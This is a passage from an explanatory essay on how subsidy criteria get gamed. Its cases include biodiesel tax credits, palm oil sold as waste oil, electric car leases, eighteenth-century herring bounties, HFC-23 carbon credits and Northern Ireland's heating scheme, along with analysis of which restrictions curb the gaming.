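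This condition was probably easy to meet, because a blender normally knows where a cargo came from and where it is going. It was also narrow, since American biodiesel exported to Europe still earned a dollar a gallon. Zemo's *US closes controversial biofuels tax loophole* (2009) reports European producers' complaint that such fuel made up 90 percent of the subsidised volume reaching them. An earlier House bill, described in IISD's *European Commission launches investigation into U.S. biodiesel subsidies*, would have limited the credit to biodiesel sold in the United States. That would have stopped American taxpayers from subsidising European drivers but hurt American producers, who by 2008 sold much of their output abroad.

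The US blending credit for biodiesel expired at the end of 2024. Its successor goes to producers in the United States, so traders can no longer claim a credit by shipping foreign biodiesel through an American port.

### Palm oil sold as waste

The European Union, Britain and the United States all favour biofuel made from waste, such as used restaurant frying oil. Used oil can therefore sell for more than fresh oil. In 2019 the EU also decided to phase out palm oil in biofuels because of its links to deforestation. By the end of 2023, the EU's use of conventional palm oil for fuel had fallen 80 percent from its 2019 peak of about 3 million tonnes, according to the transport news site Trans.info. Fuel from used cooking oil now makes up over a third of European biofuel consumption, according to *Used Cooking Oil*, a study by the Brussels campaign group Transport & Environment.

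A seller can collect the premium by passing off fresh palm oil as used, or by mixing some into a cargo of real waste oil. Besides relabelling the oil, the seller can re-route it through an exporter or country from which waste oil would plausibly come, such as China, which has a large industry collecting used cooking oil. The US Department of Agriculture alleged that Indonesian palm oil had travelled through China as used cooking oil to a Singapore refinery owned by the Finnish fuel company Neste. Neste replied that its own analyses of Chinese oil did not support this, according to Fastmarkets' *Neste challenges USDA’s UCO fraud claims*.

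Such tests have limited value because used cooking oil and fresh oil are chemically similar. The main safeguard is a system of private certificates. The largest certifier covered 4.85 million tonnes of used cooking oil in 2022, 40 percent more than the year before, according to S&P Global's *New biofuel data triggers fresh fraud concerns over EU imports* (2023). People may have started saving oil they used to pour away, or mislabelling other oil as used. There is no reliable estimate of the fraudulent share.

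The evidence is better for palm oil mill effluent, an oily mill residue that also counts as waste. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found that Indonesia exported more of it in 2022–24 than its mills could realistically have produced. In February 2026 Indonesian police detained 11 people on suspicion of bribing officials to help disguise palm oil as this residue. The companies under investigation had supplied Neste and the Italian energy company Eni, according to SourceMaterial's *Indonesian exporters in palm oil probe supplied European fuel majors* (2026).

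Eni and Neste both responded in Palm Oil Magazine's *Alleged POME Fraud in Indonesia Raises Red Flags* (2026). Eni said it had no direct contract with the firms and its certified suppliers had dropped them. Neste had told its suppliers to exclude them, and said laboratory tests of shipments from 2023 to 2025 were consistent with waste. Comparing exports with mill capacity cannot show whether a particular shipment was fraudulent, so Neste's results and EIA's could both be right.

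Selling fresh oil as waste is already fraud, so another ban would add little. Governments could inspect more collectors and exporters, but honest sellers would bear part of the cost, and traders warned S&P Global that tighter controls could raise prices. Transport & Environment wants a limit on imports, which would be easier to enforce. But Europe imports 80 percent of its used cooking oil, so a tight limit would also keep out a lot of real waste. In March 2026 the Indonesian investigation was still open, and Europe still favoured oil classed as waste.

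### Electric cars on lease

The Inflation Reduction Act, the climate law that Congress passed in 2022, offered a tax credit of up to $7,500 to people who bought an electric car. The car had to be assembled in North America, and from April 2023 minimum shares of its battery minerals and parts had to come from approved places. The law also capped the car's price and the buyer's income, with an income limit of $300,000 for a married couple. A separate credit of $7,500 went to businesses that acquired electric vehicles, without any of these conditions. In late December 2022 the Treasury announced that a business could claim this credit on a car it leased to a private driver.

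An electric Hyundai built in South Korea qualified for no tax credit if a driver bought it, but for $7,500 if a finance company bought it and leased it to the same driver. Using registrations and dealers' records, Allcott, Kane and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effects of “Buy American”* that leasing became at least $5,000 cheaper relative to buying. Among models that had lost the buyer's credit because of where they were built, the leased share rose by 40 to 45 percentage points relative to the trend for gasoline cars. The leased share of all electric cars rose from 15 percent in December 2022 to 30 percent a year later, according to NBER's *The Inflation Reduction Act and the Electric Vehicle Market* (2025).

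Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote had been decisive in passing the law, regarded this as a loophole. He told Fortune (2023) that the administration was ignoring the law's purpose of bringing manufacturing back to America and securing supply chains. On this reading, Congress meant the commercial credit for delivery vans and company fleets. The finance company's ownership of a leased car was a formality, and the private driver who leased it was the same kind of customer covered by the conditions on the buyer's credit.

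The Treasury replied that the exemption was in the statute and that tax law had long treated a leased car as belonging to the leasing company. Before 2022, leasing companies could indeed claim the older credit on cars they leased to individuals, so Congress had reason to know that a credit for businesses would reach ordinary drivers. Green Car Reports, a car news site, argued that the wording was "not at all an accident". Foreign carmakers pointed out that they were building the American factories the law was supposed to encourage, while their imported cars earned buyers no credit.

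The Treasury has the better legal argument, but the lease credit did badly as policy. Allcott and colleagues estimate that it produced between 45 and 68 cents of benefit for each dollar the government spent. Many people who leased a foreign electric car would otherwise have bought an American one, or the foreign one without a subsidy, so the credit moved profits to foreign firms and put few additional electric cars on the road. The rules on where cars and batteries came from caused 85 percent of the shift to leasing, and the income limit caused the rest.

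Some dealers went further and proposed that a customer lease the car, let the finance company collect the credit, and buy the car soon afterwards. Allcott and colleagues found that this was rare in Texas registrations. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the Treasury proposed in January 2025 to deny the credit if the lease did not count as a real lease for tax purposes, because the car would then count as bought for resale. The rule would have excluded sales disguised as leases but not ordinary three-year leases.

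Congress ended both credits in September 2025, which closed the leasing route but also removed the subsidy for cars that met every condition. According to Allcott and colleagues, applying the purchase rules on assembly and batteries to leases would have closed most of the gap, although high earners would still have had a reason to lease.

### Did the final use change?

Glasgow's magistrates could charge a duty on ale that breweries in and around the city brought in for sale. The brewers at one brewery just outside the city agreed to sell all their ale to a man named Monro, who then supplied it to their old customers. In 1783, in *Magistrates and Town Council of Glasgow v Murdoch, Warren, and Co*, the House of Lords called this an evasion and held that the brewers still owed the duty.

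The test also works for subsidies. It compares who finally uses the goods with who would have used them if the qualifying route had been closed. Relanded tobacco went to smokers at home, as it would have if the ship had never sailed. Malaysian biodiesel bound for Europe still reached Europe, with a little American diesel added. Palm oil with false papers went into the fuel tanks the EU was trying to keep it out of. In each case the payment was for a detour or a document. The test does not separate fraud from legal gaming, since it also covers the biodiesel traders, who broke no law.

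Whether leasing changed a car's final use depends on what the driver would have done otherwise. Someone who would have bought the same Hyundai anyway uses it the same way under a different contract. If the driver would have bought an electric car made in Tennessee, leasing changed the final use in the way the manufacturing rules were meant to prevent. If the driver would have bought a gasoline car, the lease cut emissions, which was also a goal of the law. Allcott and colleagues' estimates suggest that this last group was small. Someone who cared only about emissions could still defend leasing for those drivers, but Manchin could not, because he cared about where the cars came from.

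## Sham compliance

In sham compliance, people make or do something only because it counts toward a government payment, as Hanoi's rat farmers did. The tobacco, biodiesel and cars in the earlier schemes, by contrast, were ordinary goods that somebody wanted.

Sham compliance depends on two comparisons. Let *P* be the payment, *K* the lowest cost of meeting the criterion, *C* the further cost of doing the job properly and *V* what the proper job is worth to the recipient. A sham is profitable when *P* is greater than *K*. Someone who has already qualified will do the job properly only when *V* is greater than *C*, and *P* does not affect that choice because they receive it either way. A larger payment therefore attracts more claimants without giving any of them a reason to work harder. Officials can raise *K* by making it more expensive to meet the criterion without real work, or raise *V*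 by tying part of the payment to the result. The British government tried both during more than a century of subsidising herring.

### Fish cured for the inspector

Britain taxed salt in the early eighteenth century, and curers needed a lot of it to preserve herring. To make up for the tax, the government paid them an allowance on fish they exported. Parliament admitted in the preamble to the *Salt Duties Act 1718* that the allowance was well above the duty on the salt they used, so a curer could profit from any fish that got past the officer at the port. Some used a cure so poor that, in Parliament's words, "it will but just serve the Examination upon shipping it off". The fish spoiled before it reached foreign markets, which gave British herring a bad reputation.

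Parliament abolished the allowance from June 1719 and let curers have salt free of duty instead. That ended the profit on bad fish, but a curer could now sell untaxed salt to households. To stop this, the Act required curers to keep the salt in a warehouse that the owner and a salt officer locked jointly. The owner had to swear at the start of each season that all of it was for curing fish for export, and afterwards to account for the salt removed, with certificates from the ports. Anyone who sold the salt illegally forfeited 20 shillings (one pound) a bushel, and two-thirds of the fine went to the informer. Offenders who could not pay faced a whipping and up to three months' hard labour.

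### The tonnage bounty

In 1750 Parliament began paying owners of herring busses a bounty of 30 shillings per ton of capacity. Busses were decked vessels of 20 to 80 tons, like those Dutch crews used to follow the shoals and cure their catch at sea. Owners also received duty-free salt and 2 shillings and 8 pence for each barrel they exported. In 1757 Parliament passed *An Act for allowing a further bounty on vessels*, and by 1759 the rate was 50 shillings a ton.

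An officer can measure a hull in harbour but can't see from shore how hard a crew is fishing off Shetland. Parliament also valued the fishery for more than its catch. The preamble to the *White Herring Fisheries Act 1771* described it as "a nursery for seamen", whom the navy could use in wartime, and a source of work for the poor.

Smith, who became a commissioner of customs in Edinburgh in 1778, added an attack on the herring bounty to a later edition of *The Wealth of Nations*. The government paid the bounty according to the size of the ship, not "her diligence or success in the fishery". Smith feared that too many owners fitted out vessels to catch "not the fish, but the bounty". By his account, all of Scotland's herring boats brought in four barrels of herring in 1759, and each barrel cost the government £113 15s in bounties.

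This is the most quoted figure about the bounty, but it comes from a very small fleet. Four barrels at that price come to £455, which would cover the bounty on only 182 tons of shipping at 50 shillings a ton, or about four vessels of average size. Britain was also at war with France that year. Smith gives a second figure of £159 7s 6d for a barrel repacked for sale, but it should be £170 12s 6d by his own rule that three barrels packed at sea make two for the market.

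Smith's appendix has much better evidence, an official account of every buss fitted out in Scotland from 1771 to 1781, when the bounty was back at 30 shillings. It lists the number of empty barrels each fleet took to sea, so readers can work out how full the vessels came home.

| Year | Busses | Barrels carried out | Barrels caught | Share filled | Tonnage bounty | Bounty per barrel caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
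| 1771 | 29 | 5,948 | 2,832 | 48% | £2,085 | 14s 9d |
| 1772 | 168 | 41,316 | 22,237 | 54% | £11,055 | 9s 11d |
| 1773 | 190 | 42,333 | 42,055 | 99% | £12,510 | 5s 11d |
| 1774 | 248 | 59,303 | 56,365 | 95% | £16,952 | 6s 0d |
| 1775 | 275 | 69,144 | 52,879 | 76% | £19,316 | 7s 4d |
| 1776 | 294 | 76,329 | 51,863 | 68% | £21,290 | 8s 3d |
| 1777 | 240 | 62,679 | 43,313 | 69% | £17,592 | 8s 1d |
| 1778 | 220 | 56,390 | 40,958 | 73% | £16,316 | 8s 0d |
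| 1779 | 206 | 55,194 | 29,367 | 53% | £15,287 | 10s 5d |
| 1780 | 181 | 48,315 | 19,885 | 41% | £13,446 | 13s 6d |
| 1781 | 135 | 33,992 | 16,593 | 49% | £9,614 | 11s 7d |
| All years | 2,186 | 550,943 | 378,347 | 69% | £155,464 | 8s 2d |

An owner interested only in the bounty would have had little reason to fill barrels. The busses filled nearly all of theirs in 1773 and more than two-thirds over the whole period. Some crews that came home with half-empty vessels may have barely tried to fish, but a year with few herring would produce the same accounts. The table is therefore weak evidence of sham voyages, though it shows that the fish were expensive.

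The cost of the subsidy depends on what is counted as part of it. Smith calculated that each exported barrel cured with foreign salt cost the government £1 7s 5¾d, when a good barrel sold for about a guinea (21 shillings). But 12s 6d of that was uncollected salt duty, which Smith conceded in his appendix should perhaps not count as a bounty on exported fish. Without it, the cost was just under 15 shillings, or about 70 percent of the price. According to Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Fisheries* (1823), a House of Commons committee found in 1785 that the herring fishery was costing almost £20,000 a year, equal to 75 percent of the value of the fish that the subsidised vessels caught.

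### What happened to the small boats

Smith also argued that the bounty had ruined a better fishery. The Dutch needed large vessels because they lived far from the herring. In Scotland the shoals came into the sea lochs, where people in open boats could catch them and carry them ashore the same day. These fishermen received no tonnage bounty, so they could not sell cured fish as cheaply as the owners of the busses could. Smith wrote that the boat fishery had once been "very considerable" and was now "gone almost entirely to decay".

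Smith admitted having no precise figures for the boat fishery. Customs officers kept records of the busses because they had to pay bounties on them, but nobody had counted the boats. The price evidence is inconclusive too. Smith had heard that a barrel of herring cost 16 shillings before the bounty and 25 in recent years, but he noted that herring had been scarce and that the cask, which was included in the price, had gone up by about 3 shillings during the American war. An old man whose memory Smith trusted said that more than fifty years earlier a barrel had cost a guinea (21 shillings). Smith concluded only that the bounty had not made herring cheaper.

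Herripedia's *Smith, Adam*, an article on a website about the history of the herring trade, offers other explanations for the decline. In the western Highlands, landlords had often owned the fishermen's boats and houses. War cut off trade with the West Indian slave plantations, which had bought much of the west coast's herring. Small villages had no customs house and so had trouble getting duty-free salt. The article also notes that the number of busses fell by more than half between 1776 and 1781, and argues that the boat fishery should have recovered then if the busses had been holding it back. But those were war years, and a village that had sold its boats could hardly replace them in a season or two. Smith's mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that it ruined the boat fishery is what people told Smith.

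### The defence of the busses

Smith's figures may also leave out much of the catch. According to Herripedia, the historian J. Travis Jenkins argued in 1927 that owners had to report only their first voyage of the year to claim the bounty, and that a buss usually made two or three. Jenkins accused Smith of deliberately manipulating the statistics. If the later voyages caught as much as the first, the average bounty per barrel falls from 8s 2d to about 4s for two voyages and under 3s for three. The four barrels of 1759 might also be the catch from a single voyage.

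The correction probably applies less to the last years in the table. In 1778 Parliament moved the start of the season from June to October, and Herripedia suggests that busses may then have had time for only one official voyage. The charge of manipulation seems too strong, because Smith printed the official account in full and may not have known what it omitted.

A buss was also expensive to run. A writer in 1696 estimated £80 a year for repairs and £335 for materials and supplies. The average bounty in Smith's table is £71, so an owner who equipped a vessel properly and then made no effort to fish would have lost a lot of money. Smith reports that almost all the companies founded in 1750 to collect the bounty lost most or all of their capital, even though the government also paid their investors 3 percent a year for 14 years. He blamed the losses on the companies' ignorance of fishing. Sailing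 only for the bounty could be profitable only if an owner kept *K* very low, with few supplies and a short trip.

Whether a poor catch made a voyage a sham depends on the bounty's goal. If the goal was to train sailors for the navy, tonnage may have been a reasonable criterion, because after three months at sea the crew of a buss had learned to handle a decked ship even if they came home with empty barrels. Smith acknowledged the argument that a bounty could supply sailors more cheaply than a large peacetime navy. But people had told him that the boats had once employed as many seamen as the busses did. If that was true, and the bounty had driven the boats out of business, it had added almost no sailors to the national total.

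### Conditions on the herring bounty

The government added conditions throughout the life of the bounty. Owners had to cure their fish by approved methods to qualify, because British herring was much worse than Dutch. Smith wrote in a 1780 letter that one could "scarcely imagine the difference". By 1808 the law specified how nets had to be attached for a vessel to count as deep-sea fishing, presumably to stop owners from collecting the bounty for fishing close to shore.

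The tonnage bounty that Parliament created for Ireland in 1819 shows how far these rules had developed. Under the *Irish Fisheries Act, 1819*, the rate was again 50 shillings a ton, but no vessel could claim for more than 60 tons. A herring vessel had to carry 16 bushels of salt for every 12 barrels of fish it could hold. It had to sail to an appointed rendezvous, where an inspector boarded it to check the salt and barrels, and then fish for three months or until it had a full cargo. The master had to keep a journal and hand it in. An honest crew would have bought the salt and stayed at sea anyway, so the rules mainly added time and paperwork for them, but they considerably raised *K* for an owner who wanted only the bounty.

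The Act also tied 30 of the 50 shillings per ton to landing well-cured fish. The owner earned this part at 6 shillings for each barrel of gutted herring and 4 for ungutted. The other 20 shillings depended on tonnage alone. A 60-ton vessel that met the conditions and caught nothing received £60. To collect the full £150, it had to land 300 barrels of gutted herring. Fish the crew bought at sea also counted, so a buss owner now had a reason to buy from small boats. In 1820, *An Act for the further Encouragement and Improvement of the British Fisheries* extended the same division to British vessels fishing for cod, ling and hake.

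By then, the British government had shifted most of its herring subsidy from ships to fish. It began paying 1 shilling a barrel in 1786, and raised this to 2 shillings in 1795 and 4 in 1815, according to *Free Trade and State Formation* (2000), a history of fisheries policy. Small boats could also claim this bounty. Nobody could now profit by sailing with empty barrels, but a curer could still cheat by packing too few fish, using stale ones or presenting the same barrel twice.

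The 1815 *Additional Instructions for an Officer of the Fishery* set out detailed checks to prevent improper claims for the herring bounty. Curers had to gut and pack the herring within 24 hours of the catch, and swear that they had done so and had not already presented the fish for bounty. A standard barrel had to contain at least 235 pounds of herring, not counting salt and brine. Officers burned a brand into each approved barrel, and added a lozenge-shaped mark if the curer later repacked the fish, so that nobody could claim the bounty on them again. The instructions came with 25 forms. Officers were not to seize goods for trifling errors, because Parliament had just allowed the fishery commissioners to waive penalties where nobody had intended fraud.

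The Encyclopaedia Britannica article credits the change with making British herring as well regarded abroad as Dutch. It cites as evidence returns for the year to April 1818, which list 884 clearances of vessels for the herring fishery without a tonnage bounty. Only 19 vessels joined a separate scheme for the open sea in Scotland. They landed 946 barrels and received £1,308, about £1 7s 8d a barrel, nearly seven times the bounty on barrels. The comparison supports Smith's view that the government should pay for fish and not for ships. But Parliament had also set up a board of specialist commissioners and hired inspectors who knew the trade, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement in quality came from the new criterion. Even an official who shared Smith's views accepted that the fishery needed branding.

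The rules on salt were the most burdensome. By the 1810s the duty was 40 times the value of the salt, so smuggling it out of a curing house was very profitable. Parliament had passed more than thirty Acts on the subject since 1760. According to the article, large firms hardly noticed the rules, but a poor fisherman who went out occasionally could not afford to keep a stock of salt that he had to account for and might not use for months. Limits on duty-free salt could also stop real fishing. While Parliament was considering the 1815 Act, merchants prepared voyages to the North Sea and Iceland, expecting 70 pounds of duty-free salt for each hundredweight of dried fish. They abandoned the voyages when the Act allowed only 50.

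Parliament repealed the deep-sea herring bounty in the early 1820s. Under the schedule in an 1825 edition of the *Additional Instructions for an Officer of the Fishery*, the barrel bounty fell by a shilling a year from 4 shillings to 1 and stopped on 5 July 1829. Parliament redirected the money for the Scottish open-sea fishery to piers, quays and repairs to poor fishermen's boats. It also repealed the salt laws, which removed the reason for most of the oaths and locked warehouses.

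### Making a gas in order to destroy it

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, rich countries could meet part of their targets by paying for emission cuts in poorer ones. A project in a poorer country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoided, or for the amount of another gas that would cause the same warming. Nineteen of these projects were at factories that made HCFC-22, a refrigerant. Making it also produces HFC-23, a waste gas that most of these factories had released into the air. A tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide under the treaty, and a factory could burn it cheaply.

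The rules allowed credits for burning waste HFC-23 up to 3 percent of refrigerant output. At that limit, a factory that made one tonne of refrigerant could burn 30 kilograms of the gas and earn about 351 credits, worth about 3,500 euros at 10 euros each. Michael Wara calculated in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007) that factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. He estimated that the credits would cost buyers 4.7 billion euros by 2012, while directly covering the factories' costs of capturing and destroying the gas would take about 100 million.

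A factory could respond by making more refrigerant than it could otherwise sell at a profit, or by running the process less efficiently so that it produced more waste gas. The treaty's officials had expected this, so they excluded new factories and gave credits only up to a factory's past output. But within those limits, a factory still gained by producing as much waste gas as the rules covered. Lambert Schneider examined the projects' monitoring data in *Perverse Incentives under the Clean Development Mechanism* (2011) and found signs that some factories did this. At some of them, the proportion of waste gas was lower in periods when they could not earn credits for it.

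The best evidence comes from Russia, where similar projects operated under a separate part of the treaty. In *Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia* (2015), Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that every project that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas, raised its production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits for the increase. Rising demand for the factories' products would not easily explain why they all produced more waste gas just then.

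The incinerators were useful, since most of the original waste gas would otherwise have gone into the air. Suppose a factory's waste would have been 2 percent of its output, but it raised this to 3 percent to earn more credits. Two-thirds of its credits would then represent a real cut, and one-third would represent gas it made in order to burn. The credits for the extra gas wasted money and also raised emissions, because a buyer could use each one to emit another tonne of carbon dioxide.

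In 2011 the scheme's board lowered the limit from 3 percent to 1 percent, which cut the maximum to about 117 credits per tonne of refrigerant. The European Union, the main buyer, barred the credits from its carbon market from May 2013. Neither step required factories to keep burning HFC-23. In 2016 India ordered its producers to destroy it at their own expense. Such an order gives a factory no reason to make more waste, but it must bear a cost that foreign buyers had been covering many times over.

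### Heat that paid for itself

Northern Ireland's government launched a scheme in November 2012 to persuade businesses to replace oil and gas heating with renewable sources, mostly boilers that burn wood pellets. It promised to pay a fixed rate, rising with inflation, for each kilowatt-hour of heat over 20 years. The rate for boilers below 100 kilowatts was 5.9 pence, and the government's consultants had estimated that the pellets cost 4.39 pence.

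A business could therefore make money by burning pellets whether or not it needed the heat. A 99-kilowatt boiler running all year would produce about 867,000 kilowatt-hours. On those figures, the owner would receive £51,000, spend £38,000 on fuel and keep £13,000, before the price of the boiler. If 15 percent of the fuel's energy was lost, the margin would be only about half as large. Cheaper pellets would increase it, and the owner could install several boilers. The rate had a notch at 100 kilowatts, dropping to 1.5 pence for boilers that size or larger, and many applicants installed two or more 99-kilowatt boilers when one larger boiler would have been enough.

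A similar scheme in Great Britain paid its full rate only for the first 1,314 hours of a boiler's use each year (15 percent of the time), and much less after that. Northern Ireland left this rule out. The public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Patrick Coghlin, which reported in 2020, traced the omission to a mistake by consultants. They had advised that a lower second rate was unnecessary because the subsidy was below the cost of fuel. Officials and ministers did not notice that the figures in the consultants' own report showed the opposite.

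Ofgem, the energy regulator that ran the scheme for the government, advised officials in 2012 to wait for cost controls that Great Britain was preparing. In 2013 a businesswoman who sold energy-saving equipment told the department that customers had lost interest in using less heat because the scheme paid them to use more. The government didn't introduce a lower second rate until November 2015. Businesses learned of the change in advance, and 984 applied in the three months from September, nearly half of all applications ever received. The scheme closed to new applicants in February 2016. Northern Ireland's auditor put the potential cost to the local budget at £490 million over 20 years, and the dispute over who was responsible helped bring down the government in January 2017.

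The best-known allegation of abuse, made anonymously, is that a farmer expected to collect about £1 million over 20 years for heating an empty shed. There is no reliable figure for how much heat people wasted this way. Many of the boilers warmed poultry houses, and chicks need heat. A farmer who switched from gas and kept the houses at the same temperature was doing what the government wanted, though the subsidy was very generous. A farmer who also left the doors open was producing some heat only to collect the subsidy, and the meter readings would not show how much. The same difficulty arises with a subsidised data centre that runs pointless calculations to appear busy.

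The inquiry attributed the scheme's failure to an accumulation of errors rather than corruption, and called the scheme a "project too far" for a small government without the staff to run it. Most claimants could collect the money without making a false statement, because the regulations paid the same rate for heat however much they used.

The lower second rate made burning extra pellets unprofitable after 1,314 hours. Based on the 2012 figures, the most an owner could make from useless heat in a year fell from £13,000 to about £2,000 per boiler. The rate at first applied only to new boilers, so the government extended it to the earlier ones in 2017. Owners who had borrowed to buy boilers, relying on a 20-year promise, challenged the extension in court and lost. In 2019 the government cut payments again, from about £13,000 to about £2,000 a year for a typical boiler, including for farmers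 who had wasted no heat.

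## Secondary restrictions and the arguments about them

Northern Ireland removed most of the profit from producing useless heat by changing how much it paid. Other governments have restricted who can claim or which goods count, or have required claimants to keep certain records. Secondary restrictions fall into seven kinds, according to what they limit.

| What the restriction limits | Example |
|---|---|
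| Who may claim | Kyoto officials gave HFC-23 credits only to existing refrigerant factories |
| Where inputs come from | From 2008, biodiesel made and burned abroad earned no American credit |
| Whether the activity is new | The American research credit covers only spending above a base amount |
| When it happens | British curers had to gut and pack herring within 24 hours of the catch |
| Who trades with whom | The US Treasury proposed denying the electric car credit on leases that were really sales to the driver |
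| How much the government pays | Great Britain paid its full rate for renewable heat only for a boiler's first 1,314 hours a year |
| What claimants must document or repay | Hunters at Fort Benning had to state where they had killed each pig |

Caps lower the payment *P*, while most rules on inputs, timing and trading partners raise *K*, the lowest cost of meeting the criterion. A record-keeping rule has little effect on either unless somebody checks the records, but a false record gives the government grounds for a *clawback*, the recovery of money it has already paid.

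### Riders on the American chip grants

A *rider* is a condition that serves a goal other than the subsidy's own. Unlike a secondary restriction, it would still have a purpose if nobody tried to game the subsidy. Without gaming, the army would not need to know where hunters had killed their pigs, but a government that wanted grant recipients to buy domestic steel would still have a reason to require it.

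The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants, loans and loan guarantees for semiconductor factories in the United States. Supporters wanted more chips made at home because almost all of the most advanced ones came from Asia. In early 2023 the Commerce Department told companies asking for more than $150 million to explain how they would provide childcare for their factory and construction workers. Applicants had to pay construction workers the locally prevailing wage, and the department strongly encouraged agreements with construction unions. It also wanted plans for hiring disadvantaged people, buying from minority-owned suppliers and using renewable energy.

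The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that these conditions would take money and time away from making chips. Congress had fixed the total funding, so more expensive factories would mean fewer of them. Skilled builders were already scarce, and union agreements would shut out much of the construction workforce, 88 percent of which was non-union in 2022. Cato also argued that the delay would be too risky if the subsidies were meant to prepare the country for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

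Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, defended the childcare condition as a way to staff the factories. She argued that the industry had to hire more women to find enough workers, and that many women could not take the jobs without childcare. If she was right, the condition served the original goal and was not really a rider. The columnist Catherine Rampell, whom Cato quotes, objected that companies would already be paying for childcare if it attracted more workers than higher wages did. That is a good argument about one company, but a chipmaker that raises wages may just take workers from another subsidised factory, whereas childcare could bring in people who would otherwise not work. Cato responds that zoning and licensing rules restrict the supply of childcare, so the extra demand may mostly raise prices for other local parents.

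It is harder to argue that supplier diversity conditions help to make chips. Supporters can say that public money should serve several public aims, and that adding a condition to a grant officials are already auditing is cheaper than running a separate programme. Conditions can also win the votes a subsidy needs to pass, but that defence is weak here because the department added many of them after Congress had voted.

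Cato also criticised two financial conditions, which look more like secondary restrictions. One required companies that received more than $150 million to share part of any cash flow that exceeded their own forecasts by a set margin. Cato pointed out that chipmakers rely on very good years to cover very bad ones, and Samsung expressed alarm. But an applicant can make a project seem to need a bigger grant by forecasting low returns, and profit sharing reduces the gain from doing so.

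The other condition concerned share buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares. The Act barred companies from using grant money for them. A company could easily comply by spending the grant on a factory it had already planned and using the cash this freed up for buybacks. The department therefore gave preference to companies that promised not to buy back any shares for five years. This was harder to game, though Congress had voted against a general ban.

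In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in exchange for grants it had not yet paid, and Intel announced that the profit-sharing and clawback terms on its earlier grant money would end.

### Do controls multiply?

Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist, argued in a 1950 lecture that one intervention leads to the next. A government caps the price of milk to help poor families, and the farmers with the highest costs stop selling it. To keep them in business, the government caps the price of fodder, then the prices fodder growers pay, until it either controls the whole economy or gives up. From the late 1970s, Edward Kane, an American economist, described a similar cycle in banking, which he called the "regulatory dialectic". Regulators impose a rule, banks find a way around it, and regulators respond with another. For example, when American law limited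 the interest banks could pay depositors, banks competed by giving away toasters.

Applied to subsidies, the argument is that officials cannot observe the goal itself, so any restriction they add is another criterion that claimants will try to meet as cheaply as possible. If the new criterion is as easy to game as the old one, gaming continues, and officials unwilling to end the subsidy have to add another restriction.

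The argument that each restriction leads to another rests on a weak premise, that each criterion is as easy to game as the last. Suppose a sham claim brings in £1,000 and costs £200 to arrange. A rule that raises the cost to £600 still leaves a profit, so officials will probably need another rule, but one that raises it to £1,100 ends the sham and no further rule is needed.

Hanoi's switch from whole rats to tails fits the argument, since the new criterion was easier to game than the old. So does duty-free salt for herring, on which Parliament passed more than thirty Acts. But Congress needed only one clause to end the biodiesel credit for foreign fuel that tankers were carrying to Europe, because a cargo's origin and destination already appear in commercial records that are hard to fake. An oath, by contrast, is easy to swear falsely unless somebody investigates. The argument is therefore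 a good warning about restrictions that rely on easily faked evidence, but it does not show that restrictions in general fail.

Kane's point that banks adapt faster than their regulators holds up better. Paper mills also moved faster than the government, collecting billions of dollars in the year before Congress excluded their fuel. Even a fully effective restriction can take effect after most of the money has been paid out.

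### Restrictions that sort claimants

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, showed that the burden of meeting a condition, which economists usually count as waste, can be worth imposing. They studied welfare, where a government wants to help people with low earning power but can observe only what they earn, so someone who could earn more may work less to qualify.

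In their example, A earns 2 for each unit of effort and B earns 1. Each has utility ln(*C*) + ln(10 − *E*), where *C* is consumption and *E* is effort. The government taxes A and gives the money to B by paying anyone who earns no more than a set limit. The payment must be small enough that A would rather earn a full income and pay the tax than keep earnings within the limit and collect the payment.

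| Scheme | Payment | A earns | B earns | A's utility | B's utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | none | 10.000 | 5.000 | 3.912 | 3.219 | 7.131 |
| Limit set at what B would choose to earn | 1.250 | 10.625 | 4.375 | 3.783 | 3.454 | 7.237 |
| Limit set lower | 1.575 | 10.788 | 3.600 | 3.748 | 3.500 | 7.248 |

Lowering the limit to 3.6 forces B to earn less than B would like. This is a small sacrifice for B, but A would have to cut earnings much further to pose as B. The government can therefore raise the payment without giving A a reason to do so. Total earnings fall from 15 to about 14.4. B has slightly less to spend but more free time, and ends up better off. The gain in total utility from the lower limit is only about a tenth of the gain from the transfer.

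A condition that serves no other purpose can still help by deterring people who value the benefit less. Nichols and Zeckhauser call such conditions "ordeals", and suggest that tedious paperwork may be one. If a benefit is worth 100 to one applicant and 10 to another, a form whose burden is 11 on the same scale deters only the second.

The argument has two premises that need checking in each case. The restriction must be a much greater burden on impostors than on the intended recipients, or the benefit must be worth much more to the intended recipients. The money saved, or the better use of it, must also be worth more than the burden on honest claimants. Many ordeals for businesses don't satisfy the first premise. Filling in a form takes about the same work whatever the claim, so it deters small claims rather than false ones. If the work costs £3,000, a company entitled to £2,000 of relief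 gives up, while one that has invented a £50,000 claim carries on. China's InnoCom programme had a related problem, because the cost of certification was almost unrelated to a firm's productivity.

### Paperwork and established firms

Critics also argue that restrictions protect incumbents. A large company already has tax lawyers and record systems, and can spread the cost of an application over a large claim. A small or new company may spend more on applying than it would receive. Established firms also have lobbyists, who can help write rules that suit the firms. The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for this kind of benefit.

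The argument about costs does not depend on the argument about lobbying, since the salt rules kept poor fishermen out of herring curing whether or not any large curer wanted this.

Pasachoff (2020), in *Federal Grant Rules and Realities in the Intergovernmental Administrative State*, found that American federal agencies almost never withhold grant money from states, cities and charities that fail to meet a grant's substantive requirements, but often reclaim it for breaches of procedure. Camden, Detroit, Flint and Stockton, all in financial trouble, had to repay millions of dollars because of poor records in outdated accounting systems. Pennsylvania repaid $3 million after recording some costs as administration instead of training and correcting the entry too late.

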